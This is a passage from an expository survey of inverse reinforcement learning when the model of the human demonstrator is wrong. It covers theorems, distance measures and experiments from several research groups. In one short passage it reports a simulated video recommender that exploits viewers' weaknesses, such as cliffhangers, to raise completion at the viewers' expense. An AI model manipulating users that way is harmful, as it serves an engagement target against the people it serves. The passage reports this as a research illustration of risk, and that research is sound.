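Skalse and Abate prove that, under either standard, an error in the model is harmless exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the assumed kind of demonstrator would with an equivalent reward. A wrong β is therefore harmless under Boltzmann rationality, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

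The same argument shows that no other error is harmless under the stricter standard. Two rewards rank all policies identically only if they differ by positive scaling, by potential-based shaping, or by changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. Of these, only scaling affects Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of policies |
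|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Those that imitate a maximum-entropy demonstrator with another reward and the same optimal policies | A wrong entropy weight α |

The true β may depend on the person's reward, so people can be more careful when more is at stake, but it must be the same in every state. A walker who chooses carefully at the junction but carelessly in the side street violates the condition for getting the ranking right, but not the condition for getting the optimal policies right.

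The optimality model tolerates no misspecification because it uses behaviour only to identify which actions are optimal. Any departure from the model that changes the observed set of actions therefore changes the conclusion. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call the optimality model highly sensitive to misspecification and the Boltzmann-rational model robust to at least moderate misspecification. They place the maximum causal entropy model somewhere between the two.

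### Why it is enough to take the best action most often

Under the Boltzmann formula, an action has a higher value exactly when it has a higher probability. An observer can therefore calculate values directly from the observed frequencies:

Q̂(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + a constant for each state

For any such list of values, there is a reward that produces it. The action with the highest inferred value is always the one the demonstrator takes most often, so if that action is the best one, the inferred reward has the right optimal policy, regardless of the pattern of the remaining choices.

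An inaccurate model of the demonstrator can still affect the ranking of the options below the top one. Suppose that a walker can choose between the library (worth 3), the bakery (worth 2) and going home (worth 0), and goes to the library on 60% of mornings, home on 30% and to the bakery on 10%. An observer who assumes β = 1 correctly puts the library first but infers that home is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than the bakery. An assistant using this reward would choose correctly while the library was open, but if it closed, the assistant would choose home over the bakery.

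Systematic errors can violate the condition, as with the walker who gives in to pastries on 80% of mornings. The guarantee fails if even one state has such an error.

The condition can also fail when the demonstrator acts sensibly, because "best" here means best if all later choices are optimal. The Sophisticated diner's detour around the donut shop is not best in this sense, since a diner who could resist the donuts would take the shorter route.

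Maximum-entropy demonstrators can fail it too. Suppose the walker can go to the bakery, worth 2, or to a market with four stalls, each worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the market is worth 0.9 to someone who chooses optimally. For a maximum-entropy walker with α = 1, the variety of stalls raises the market's soft value to 0.9 × (1 + ln 4), or about 2.15, so this walker goes there on 54% of mornings. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the market is the better choice.

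### Measuring the distance between two rewards

These results classify two rewards as either equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a STARC ("standardised reward comparison") metric to distinguish small errors from large ones.

Suppose a cat has two rooms, a kitchen and a study, and at each step either stays or changes rooms. The discount factor is 0.5. A reward for the cat consists of four numbers, which are, in order, for staying in the kitchen, moving to the study, staying in the study and moving to the kitchen. A cat that likes the kitchen might receive 1 for every step that ends there and 0 for every other step, which gives (1, 0, 0, 1).

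The first step in standardising this reward is to replace it with the shortest reward that differs from it only by shaping or by changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same. A reward's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The shortest reward here is (0.6, −0.2, −0.6, 0.2), which results from shaping with Φ = 0.8 in the kitchen and 1.2 in the study. Dividing it by its length, 0.89, removes the scale and gives (0.67, −0.22, −0.67, 0.22). The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between two rewards standardised in this way, so it runs from 0 to 1.

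| Reward compared with (1, 0, 0, 1) | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −2, 0, 2): pays for moving to the kitchen, charges for leaving it | 2.45 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0): pays only for staying in the kitchen | 1 | 0.31 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0): pays for every step that ends in the study | 2 | 1 |

The function that gives reward for moving looks the most different but ranks every policy in the same way. Under the one that gives reward only for staying, it is also optimal for the cat to go to the kitchen and stay there, but some inferior policies are ranked differently. If the cat starts in the study, running back and forth forever is better than staying put under (1, 0, 0, 1), but both have zero value under (1, 0, 0, 0).

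The ordinary distance between opposite rewards is also small when the rewards themselves are small. If we multiply the kitchen-lover's and study-lover's rewards by 0.01, the ordinary distance between them falls to 0.02, but the STARC distance is still 1 because the cats want opposite things.

Skalse and Abate prove that worst-case regret, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, is low if and only if the STARC distance is small. Any other distance with this property agrees with STARC up to constant factors. A distance of 0.5 is large, since it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards.

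### Small differences in behaviour

Skalse and Abate consider a demonstrator whose policy, for every reward, differs only slightly from the one the model predicts. They prove that the inferred reward is guaranteed to be close to the true one only if the model always predicts clearly different policies for rewards that are far apart. No model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward meets this condition, so Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy both fail it.

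The problem arises when people are nearly indifferent. With β = 1, a walker who prefers route A by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of mornings, and one who prefers route B by 0.01 takes A on 49.75%. Their rewards are a STARC distance of 1 apart, yet their behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. Sampling error alone can make one walker look like the other, and an observer would need about 40,000 mornings to reduce the standard error to a quarter of a percentage point.

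Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum reward size doesn't exclude such cases if the minimum applies to the reward as written, because a large shaping term can make the reward large even when the underlying preference is negligible. Applying the minimum after removing the shaping would exclude their counterexample, so it is little evidence about people whose preferences are reasonably strong.

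### A wrong discount factor or wrong transitions

Errors about the discount factor or the environment's transitions are more troubling. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the observer cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, unless actions in the environment have no effect on what happens next. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

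In the earlier example, the walker values the bakery at 2 and the library at 3, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the observer assumes 0.89 instead, different rewards can fit the behaviour perfectly. One gives 0.03 for entering the side street and is otherwise correct. It still leads to the library when used with the correct discount factor. Another gives 89.03 for entering the street, −97 for the library, −100 for going home and 2 for the bakery. At a discount factor of 0.89, the street is worth 89.03 − 0.89 × 97, or 2.70, which is its correct value. At 0.9 it is worth only 1.73, less than the bakery, so following this reward leads to the wrong destination.

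Skalse and Abate illustrate errors about transitions with a slippery grid. Suppose that someone walks right across a floor that never slips, but the observer believes that each step has a 1% chance of sliding diagonally. The observer could infer a reward of −1 for each straight step to the right and 200 for each slide to the right, with the signs reversed for movement to the left. On the floor that the observer imagines, a step to the right is worth −0.99 + 2 = 1.01 on average, so this reward explains the behaviour. On the real floor, someone maximising this reward would walk left.

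These theorems apply well beyond the three standard models. The result on transitions covers every model in which behaviour depends on the reward only through the values of actions under optimal play, and the result on discounting covers every model in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. A more realistic model of human error will often fall under one or both. Skalse and Abate find the result on discounting surprising, since researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely find out which one a demonstrator used.

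The theorems compare the true and learned rewards under the same discount factor and transitions. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and also plans with the wrong discount factor of 0.89 would still send the walker down the side street, because 2.70 is more than 2. The errors in the reward and the planning cancel. An imitator that stays in the original environment is therefore safer than the theorems suggest, but the cancellation doesn't protect anyone who uses the learned reward elsewhere or takes it as an account of what the walker wants.

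### Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's bad case

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe the reward by a list of parameters θ. The observer picks the parameters that make the observed actions most probable under the assumed model. Hong and colleagues measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the model error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, applied to the demonstrator's real policy and the assumed one.

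Their negative result applies to any environment with a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model, any finite set of demonstrations and any limit on the model error, however small, some possible demonstrator stays within the limit but has true parameters so far from the inferred ones that the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. The observed actions are even this demonstrator's most likely ones, meaning that the probability density peaks there.

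In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The parameter θ also lies between 0 and 1, and a low θ means the person prefers low numbers. The observer sees the person choose 1 once and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the person greatly overestimates the value of numbers in a tiny interval next to 1, where the probability density is a billion times what the model predicts.

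If that interval has a width of 10⁻¹², the KL divergence is only about 0.01, and the person picks a number from the interval less than once in a thousand choices. The example therefore requires the observer to see an unlikely sample, in addition to the person having an odd bias. A representative sample would consist almost entirely of other numbers, mostly low ones, and would lead to roughly the right θ. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial, since it places the bias exactly on the actions the observer happens to see.

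### When model error limits reward error

The more hopeful theorem assumes that there is a single correct θ and that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ. This second condition means that, for every action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Under these assumptions,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

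The average is over the states the demonstrator actually visits, and the divergence matters only at the true θ. The argument is roughly that, under the wrong model, the inferred θ fits the data better than the true θ does, but by no more than the KL divergence, because no model can fit better on average than the true policy. If the fit drops steeply on both sides of its peak, an advantage that small means the two values of θ must be close.

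The limit on the squared error depends on c, the lowest curvature over the possible values of θ. For a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 choosing between two routes whose rewards differ by θ, the curvature is 0.25 when θ = 0 and shrinks as the preference for one route grows. If θ can be as large as 3, c is 0.045 and the squared error is at most 44 times the divergence.

Log-concavity fails if raising a reward makes an action less attractive and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a nine-square grid, where moving up is the best choice when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The grid is not especially contrived, and they do not establish how often ordinary problems have the same feature.

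They also derive limits on the model error itself. If the demonstrator and the observer differ only in their discount factors, γ* and γ, then with |A| actions and rewards no larger than R_max,

average KL divergence ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

A similar limit holds for wrong transitions. The model error therefore shrinks to zero as the error in the discount factor does, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. But the limit can be far too loose to use. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of 500. By comparison, the tempted walker, who chooses the wrong route on 80% of mornings, has a divergence of 0.83 from the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

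### What happened in their experiments

Actual errors were much smaller. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators on three small grids, each with a distant goal worth 3, a closer stopping place worth 1, and squares of lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. On all three grids, the error in the inferred value was small when the assumed policy was close to the actual one, and it grew less than proportionally as the two policies diverged.

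The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander where the unknown parameter was the landing pad's horizontal position. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the thrusters would accelerate the craft or had not finished learning to fly.

The team then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. Players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before reaching a pad off to one side. The researchers started with a near-optimal model of the player and mixed in more and more of the imitation program. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the model came closer to the human policy.

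This evidence is useful because the players' goal was known, so the inferred goal could be checked against it. But the test was easy in three ways. The reward had only one unknown number, which removes the shaping ambiguity that produces Skalse and Abate's results. The "human" was a single program that pooled ten players. The improved models also moved in a straight line towards that program, whereas adding a plausible bias to a model may not move it in the right direction.

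### Whether the two sets of results conflict

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so a tiny error in the discount factor can combine with a huge shaping term, as in the walker's reward of −97 for the library. Hong and colleagues exclude such combinations by limiting the size of the rewards and assuming that only one θ fits the data. Skalse and Abate object that this uniqueness fails in most real problems and that log-concavity is an opaque condition. Hong and colleagues call their uniqueness assumption rather strong and say they made it to study model error separately from ambiguity.

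The two groups also measure error differently. Suppose that a walker prefers route B by 0.1, but a temptation makes route A seem 0.2 better than it is. With β = 1, the walker takes A on 52.5% of mornings, while the Boltzmann model predicts 47.5% from the walker's true preference. An observer who assumes that model infers that A is better by 0.1. Hong and colleagues' measures give a small model error, 0.005, and a small squared reward error, 0.04. The STARC distance is 1, the largest possible, because the inferred preference is the opposite of the true one.

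Both descriptions are accurate. An assistant that always sends this walker along A makes the worst available choice, but the walker loses only 0.1 each morning. STARC measures regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst choices, so this mistake counts as much as a complete reversal of a strong preference. Hong and colleagues' measure keeps the absolute size of the mistake but depends on how the analyst writes the parameters down. Hong and colleagues agree with the researchers who use STARC that a small error in the parameters does not guarantee good performance in a new environment, because some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards.

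### How likely the bad cases are

Hong and colleagues' adversarial demonstrator is the least plausible of these cases. Nearly indifferent people are common, but misreading them usually costs them little.

Errors in discounting and transitions are harder to judge, because the examples need strange rewards, and the smaller the observer's mistake, the stranger the rewards have to be. Skalse and Abate argue that these examples can't be dismissed as rare cases, because for any true reward, some reward that fits the person's behaviour is badly wrong under a different discount factor or different transitions. A clever rule for choosing among the rewards that fit does not solve this by itself, since every rule chooses badly for some true reward.

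Knowledge that restricts both the true and the learned rewards can help. If people care only about states and actions, and the algorithm considers only rewards of that kind, it can no longer explain behaviour by a love of sliding. If only one transition carries any reward, shaping is impossible. Searching for simple or sparse rewards may help in the same way, if people's real rewards are simple or sparse. Skalse and Abate leave this mostly to future work. They find that even with such restrictions, a wrong model of the transitions preserves the full ranking of policies only if it has no effect beyond a change in β.

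Systematic human error can mislead the observer even when the rewards are ordinary. For the walker who gives in on 80% of mornings, the model error is too large for Hong and colleagues' theorem to offer much reassurance. The observer misjudges the difference in reward between the routes by 2.77, which is twice the strength of the walker's actual preference.

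## Can goals and mistakes be learned together from behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both a demonstrator's reward and their errors, even if the observer knows exactly what the demonstrator would do in every situation. A wrong behavioural model can lead to the wrong goal, but on their argument, the observer cannot avoid this risk just by assuming no particular model and learning the errors from the same data as the reward.

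They call the behavioural model a planner, p, which maps a reward R to a policy. The pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to infer from it both the goal and the way the demonstrator pursues it.

### Any reward can explain any policy

For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner that maps R to π. One such planner returns π whatever reward it receives. Without restrictions on the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward.

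Suppose the walker from the earlier examples still values the library at 3 and the bakery at 2, but cannot resist the smell of bread at the junction and always goes to the bakery from there. On days when a friend drops the walker off in the side street, out of range of the smell, the walker goes to the library. The street is still worth 2.7 at the junction, so going to the bakery is a mistake that loses 0.7 in value.

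The table shows five pairs that explain this policy perfectly. The last column shows what the walker would lose if an assistant at the junction chose the route that maximised the inferred reward.

| Planner | Reward for bakery, street, library, home | Assistant's choice | Walker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted: plans well, but always takes the bakery at the junction | 2, 0, 3, 0 | Library | 0 |
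| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Anything | Up to 2.7 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Bakery | 0.7 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0, −1, 0 | Home | 2.7 |
| Negated tempted: plans as badly as possible, but always takes the bakery at the junction | −2, 0, −3, 0 | Home | 2.7 |

The greedy planner's reward, written R_π, is 1 for whatever the walker does and 0 for everything else. Under this reward the walker makes no mistakes, so the assistant repeats the trip to the bakery. The anti-greedy planner uses −R_π, which describes a walker who hates both destinations and always picks the worst option.

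Watching the walker for longer cannot separate these explanations, since they all make the same predictions. Observing the walker in other environments can narrow the ambiguity caused by shaping, but it does not help here, because an observer can build the same kinds of pairs from a single policy that covers all the environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann also state how badly an assistant could do if it knew nothing about the reward. With regret measured against the best policy for each reward, they use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals to show that for every policy π

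max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

Whatever the assistant does, some reward makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. This is because a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. If two routes can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, the worst possible regret is 2. An assistant that always picks route A risks a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1. This is a worst-case bound and doesn't show how likely such a regret is.

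A Bayesian observer faces a version of the same problem. To calculate how probable the behaviour is under a given reward, the observer has to average over planners, weighting each by a prior probability that the observer cannot get from the behaviour.

### Does simplicity break the tie?

Scientists also face data that fit many theories, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The usual prior built on this measure halves an object's probability for every extra bit of program. They argue in four steps that such a prior does not find the true reward:

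1. Given any pair that explains π, a short piece of code can compute π by applying the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. Given π, a short piece of code can build the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs. These three are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Given a pair that fits, negating both the planner and the reward produces another pair that fits. The true reward and its opposite therefore belong to pairs of similar complexity.
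4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is much more complex than π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for a suitable choice of programming language, but the fourth is a conjecture. If it holds and the reasonable pair is 100 bits longer than the greedy one, the prior odds against the reasonable pair are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and observing behaviour cannot change those odds.

"Similar complexity" in the third step means that the two lengths differ by at most a constant. Even a small constant can matter, because a difference of 20 bits corresponds to odds of about a million to one. But there is no reason to expect the difference to favour the true reward, since code that searches for the lowest value is just as long as code that searches for the highest.

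The choice of programming language matters more. One could invent a language in which the single character "0" encodes the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations such as applying a planner or negating a reward have short programs. Ordinary languages meet this requirement, since finding the best action takes little more than a loop and a comparison. A language that made the true pair unusually short would already contain a theory of human goals and mistakes, so the pair would be identified by that theory rather than by the simplicity prior.

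Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs does not rule out the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but still allows mixtures. For the walker, one mixture follows π by rote at the junction, where every reward is zero, and acts greedily in the side street, where the library is worth 1.

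### What makes an explanation reasonable

Armstrong and Mindermann use "reasonable" to mean in agreement with human judgements about rationality. They offer no formal definition, and point out that a good one would probably solve the problem.

Their case for the fourth step begins with how detailed such a judgement is. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to represent this anchoring bias and its size, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The judgements also vary. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. People have also thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding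 a simple rule for extracting goals from behaviour.

These points show that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of information, but the conjecture requires the pair to be much longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, which may itself be enormous. For a person's behaviour, that program might work by representing the person's goals and planning, much as the shortest description of planetary motion uses the law of gravity. The reasonable pair would then be about as long as that program, and the indifferent pair would be slightly longer because it would contain the same program plus a wrapper.

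The best argument on the other side is based on the size of each mistake. Under the tempted pair, the walker loses 0.7 at the junction and nothing in the side street. A reasonable pair for a whole person would imply the size of the loss in every situation, whereas the indifferent and greedy pairs imply no losses at all. If no short program can compute the true losses from the policy, the reasonable pair must be longer than the policy. Nobody has found such a program, but this is weak evidence that none exists.

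The fourth step is therefore open. Even if it is false, the third step still leaves the true reward tied with its opposite. One extra assumption, that people do better than the worst they could do, would rule out the opposite reward and the anti-greedy pair, but not the greedy pair or the mixtures.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that there is a reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this, arguing that some human values cannot be traded off on a single scale and that people partly construct their preferences as they choose. If so, there may be no single correct way to separate a person's behaviour into a goal and mistakes.

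### Looking inside the demonstrator

The proofs assume that the observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand that loses to only one pair of cards. Her opponent Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite goals. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his manner that he has the winning cards.

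If Alice were a program, her code could settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. Another would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But the reader would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

A later post, *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access*, develops this objection. Suppose an observer can see every component of an agent and how the components connect, but has no labels for them. The observer could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. The observer could also treat almost the whole system as the part that selects actions and leave only a wire as the "preferences", which amounts to the indifferent planner. Further assumptions, such as that preferences change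 more slowly than beliefs, narrow the options.

Such assumptions can be much simpler than the goal they identify. *normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short rule that searches an agent's code for one component that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the search succeeds, the rule returns the first component as the reward, however complicated that component is. The rule fails on deliberately obscure code and would find nothing in a human brain.

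### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that an observer cannot deduce from behaviour. One such assumption is that the person is fully rational. Another is that giving in to the temptation to eat a pastry is a mistake. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give further everyday examples, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this kind of anger is bad. Programmers may add such assumptions without noticing when they correct what looks to them like an obvious error.

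It is unclear how many labelled examples are necessary. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for an algorithm to grasp the categories. It could then learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias. Without the labels, this text would just be more behaviour to predict. An algorithm could predict every word of a politician's speech and still have no reason to treat it as a sincere report of what the politician wants.

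In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate. Paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number is a bias, but it is formally very similar to paying more because the chocolate tastes better. Hindsight bias resembles neither. An algorithm might therefore classify the labelled examples correctly but misclassify new ones.

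People do interpret each other's behaviour, which suggests that the problem can be solved in practice. Schwarzer and colleagues cite research in which people had little trouble allowing for each other's mistakes. In the donut experiment described earlier, however, only 54% of participants inferred a preference for the cafe. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgements and conclude that they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong suggests that people partly rely on empathy, projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto others. A machine would then need to extract this ability from human brains or human examples, where the same difficulty could recur.

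Asking people for other kinds of evidence can reduce the number of assumptions needed. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone eats the donut but approves of a plan to avoid the shop, their action and their approval express the same preferences with different biases. Comparing them still requires judging which to trust when they conflict.

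*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a similar idea to separate inattention from indifference. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup across a desk and passes close to a laptop. The person may not care about the laptop or may not have thought about it. The robot asks the person to demonstrate again while paying attention to the laptop, then fits one reward to both demonstrations, with a separate β for each feature in each demonstration. A low β for the laptop in the first demonstration makes passing close to it weak evidence of what the person wants, while a high β in the second makes avoiding it strong evidence. This relies on the normative assumption that people show what they want when someone tells them where to look.

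### Learning the planner with a neural network

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a few assumptions would be enough in practice. They represented the planner as a value iteration network, a neural network that is structured like the standard calculation of optimal values but learns the details from data. Because the network is differentiable, they could also infer a reward by adjusting a guess until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's.

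They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This does not exclude the negated pair, so each of their two algorithms adds another assumption:

- The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows the reward in some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then holds the network fixed and infers the rewards behind 1,000 further policies.
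- The second algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies with unknown rewards.

The demonstrators were programs moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One program was optimal. The others were Naive or Sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The researchers also ran a version of each with Boltzmann noise. They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred reward and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

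| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six demonstrators with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network imitating an optimal planner | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network imitating a Boltzmann-rational planner | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network learned without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact rational planner instead of a network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

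Among the networks, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss in performance from using an approximate planner outweighed the gain from learning one. They based this on the results for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner scored 98.1% and the two learning algorithms scored 86.9% and 86.2%.

The full results support this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner scored higher than the first algorithm on all six, although it was the wrong model for five. On demonstrators with noise, the exact planner scored much lower on average, and it earned only 8.7% for the one that was Boltzmann-rational and otherwise unbiased. An exact planner that allowed for the noise might have done well on both groups, but Shah and colleagues did not report results for one. The experiment therefore does not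 show whether learning the planner works better than a good fixed assumption.

A further test showed Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the team skipped the initial training on an optimal planner and learned the network and the rewards together from scratch, planning with the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. This version still predicted the demonstrators' actions in new grids better than any other method, with 72% accuracy for the optimal demonstrator. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the same demonstrator's actions but recovered its reward almost perfectly. Accuracy is a crude measure here because several actions are often equally good, but the gap is too large to ignore. Choosing between these two methods by predictive accuracy would have favoured the one that had learned almost nothing about the goal.

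All the demonstrators were simulated. Shah and colleagues also call the assumption of a constant planner very strong, because people probably use different shortcuts for different kinds of task.

Learning about biases may itself be risky if the system that learns them has other aims. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender that tries to get each user to finish one video a day. The probability of finishing is

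exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the mismatch between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is its mismatch with the user's weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. The benefit to the user depends only on preferences and equals 10 − 100Δ_R², with zero representing whatever else the user could be doing. A recommender with full knowledge of both got users to finish about 77% of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 per video. One that simply chose the video each user would most prefer had a completion rate of 46% and left users better off by about 3.

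A recommender that knew only viewers' preferences and one that knew only their weaknesses were equally good at getting videos watched, but the second did more harm at first. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a machine should learn values directly rather than learn biases and deduce values from them. The result follows largely from how they defined the benefit, so it illustrates the danger but does not measure it.

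### Learning the reward directly

Supervised Reward Inference (SRI), the method that Schwarzer and colleagues propose, does not learn a planner at all. A neural network learns to go straight from behaviour to reward, in the way that an image classifier goes from a picture to a label. The training data consist of many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a separate collection of states whose true rewards are known. One part of the network, f, summarises the behaviour. Another part, g, uses the summary to predict the reward of any state s. Training minimises the average of

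(g(s, f(behaviour)) − R(s))²

The known rewards replace a normative assumption. They pair observed behaviour with the goals behind it, so the network does not need a rule for what counts as a mistake.

Suppose that 100 people each take the bakery route on 80% of mornings. The trainers know that the other route is better by 1 for 70 of them, who are trying to give up pastries, and that the bakery route is better by 1 for the remaining 30. For the next person with the same record, predicting that the other route is better by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 minimises the squared error. Sending everyone with this record along the other route is the best policy available, though it is wrong for 30% of them.

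Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI approaches this ideal as the number of training tasks grows. The predicted reward converges to the average reward given the behaviour, and planning with it achieves the highest average reward possible from the same evidence. The proof assumes bounded rewards, labelled states that cover the whole environment, a network that can represent the right answer, and training that finds the best possible fit. Neural network training does not guarantee the best possible fit.

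The proof also assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. In the bakery example, the method could move to a second town where only 30% of such walkers were trying to give up pastries. It would still recommend the other route, and it would now be wrong for 70% of them. Nothing in the walkers' behaviour would reveal the error, because their records would look the same in both towns. (A later section examines this ambiguity between people who differ in their goals and people who differ in their mistakes.)

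The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations were gestures in which the arm only reached towards the goal. Training covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. The score measured how much closer the object was to the goal on average, with 0 for its starting distance and 1 for the goal itself. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for one trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less, as expected, because they copy the gesture.

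SRI also worked when behaviour was consistently wrong. In another test, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal. The inferred rewards led to a score of 0.93 for reaching the goal, compared with 0.96 for the true rewards, and 0.78 for picking up and placing an object, compared with 0.90. Once the network has learned to reverse the mirroring, this behaviour contains as much information about the goal as a direct approach. Random movements are harder to use because they destroy information that training cannot restore.

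Schwarzer and colleagues also repeated the grid experiment from Shah and colleagues. SRI did at least as well as the first algorithm for every demonstrator and came close to the maximum reward. In this test, SRI received each demonstrator's full policy, which an observer of real people would not have.

The failures came mostly from gaps in the data. In the circling test with pick-and-place tasks, reducing the training set to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each lowered the score to 0.02. When the labelled states did not cover every region that a policy might explore, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the policy learned to go there. The pick-and-place reward also combines a large bonus for success with smaller rewards for grasping. Fitting the bonus reduced the squared error most, so the network fitted the grasping rewards less accurately, and the resulting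 policies often failed to grasp the object at all. To correct this, the researchers gradually increased the share of training states that came from pick-and-place movements.

Predicting the goal's position instead of a reward for every state avoided much of this trouble. With 80 tasks, it scored 0.76 in the circling test, compared with 0.50 for SRI even with 10,000 labelled states per task. A small error in a reward function can change which policy is best, while getting the position slightly wrong only moves the arm slightly off target. But this works only if the trainers already know that the goal is a position.

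Every demonstration in these experiments came from a scripted program, and the simulator supplied the true rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues list finding the true rewards of human demonstrators as an open problem. Researchers could assign goals to volunteers and record what they do, as in the Lunar Lander experiments described earlier. The labels would be reliable, but people may err differently when they pursue an assigned goal than when they pursue their own. For example, a dieter told to walk to the cafe has little reason to stop for a donut.

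## Can several imperfect demonstrators reveal a goal they share?

Supervised reward inference needs training data with known true goals. Another kind of evidence comes from several people who pursue the same unknown goal with different levels of skill, because one may do well what another does badly.

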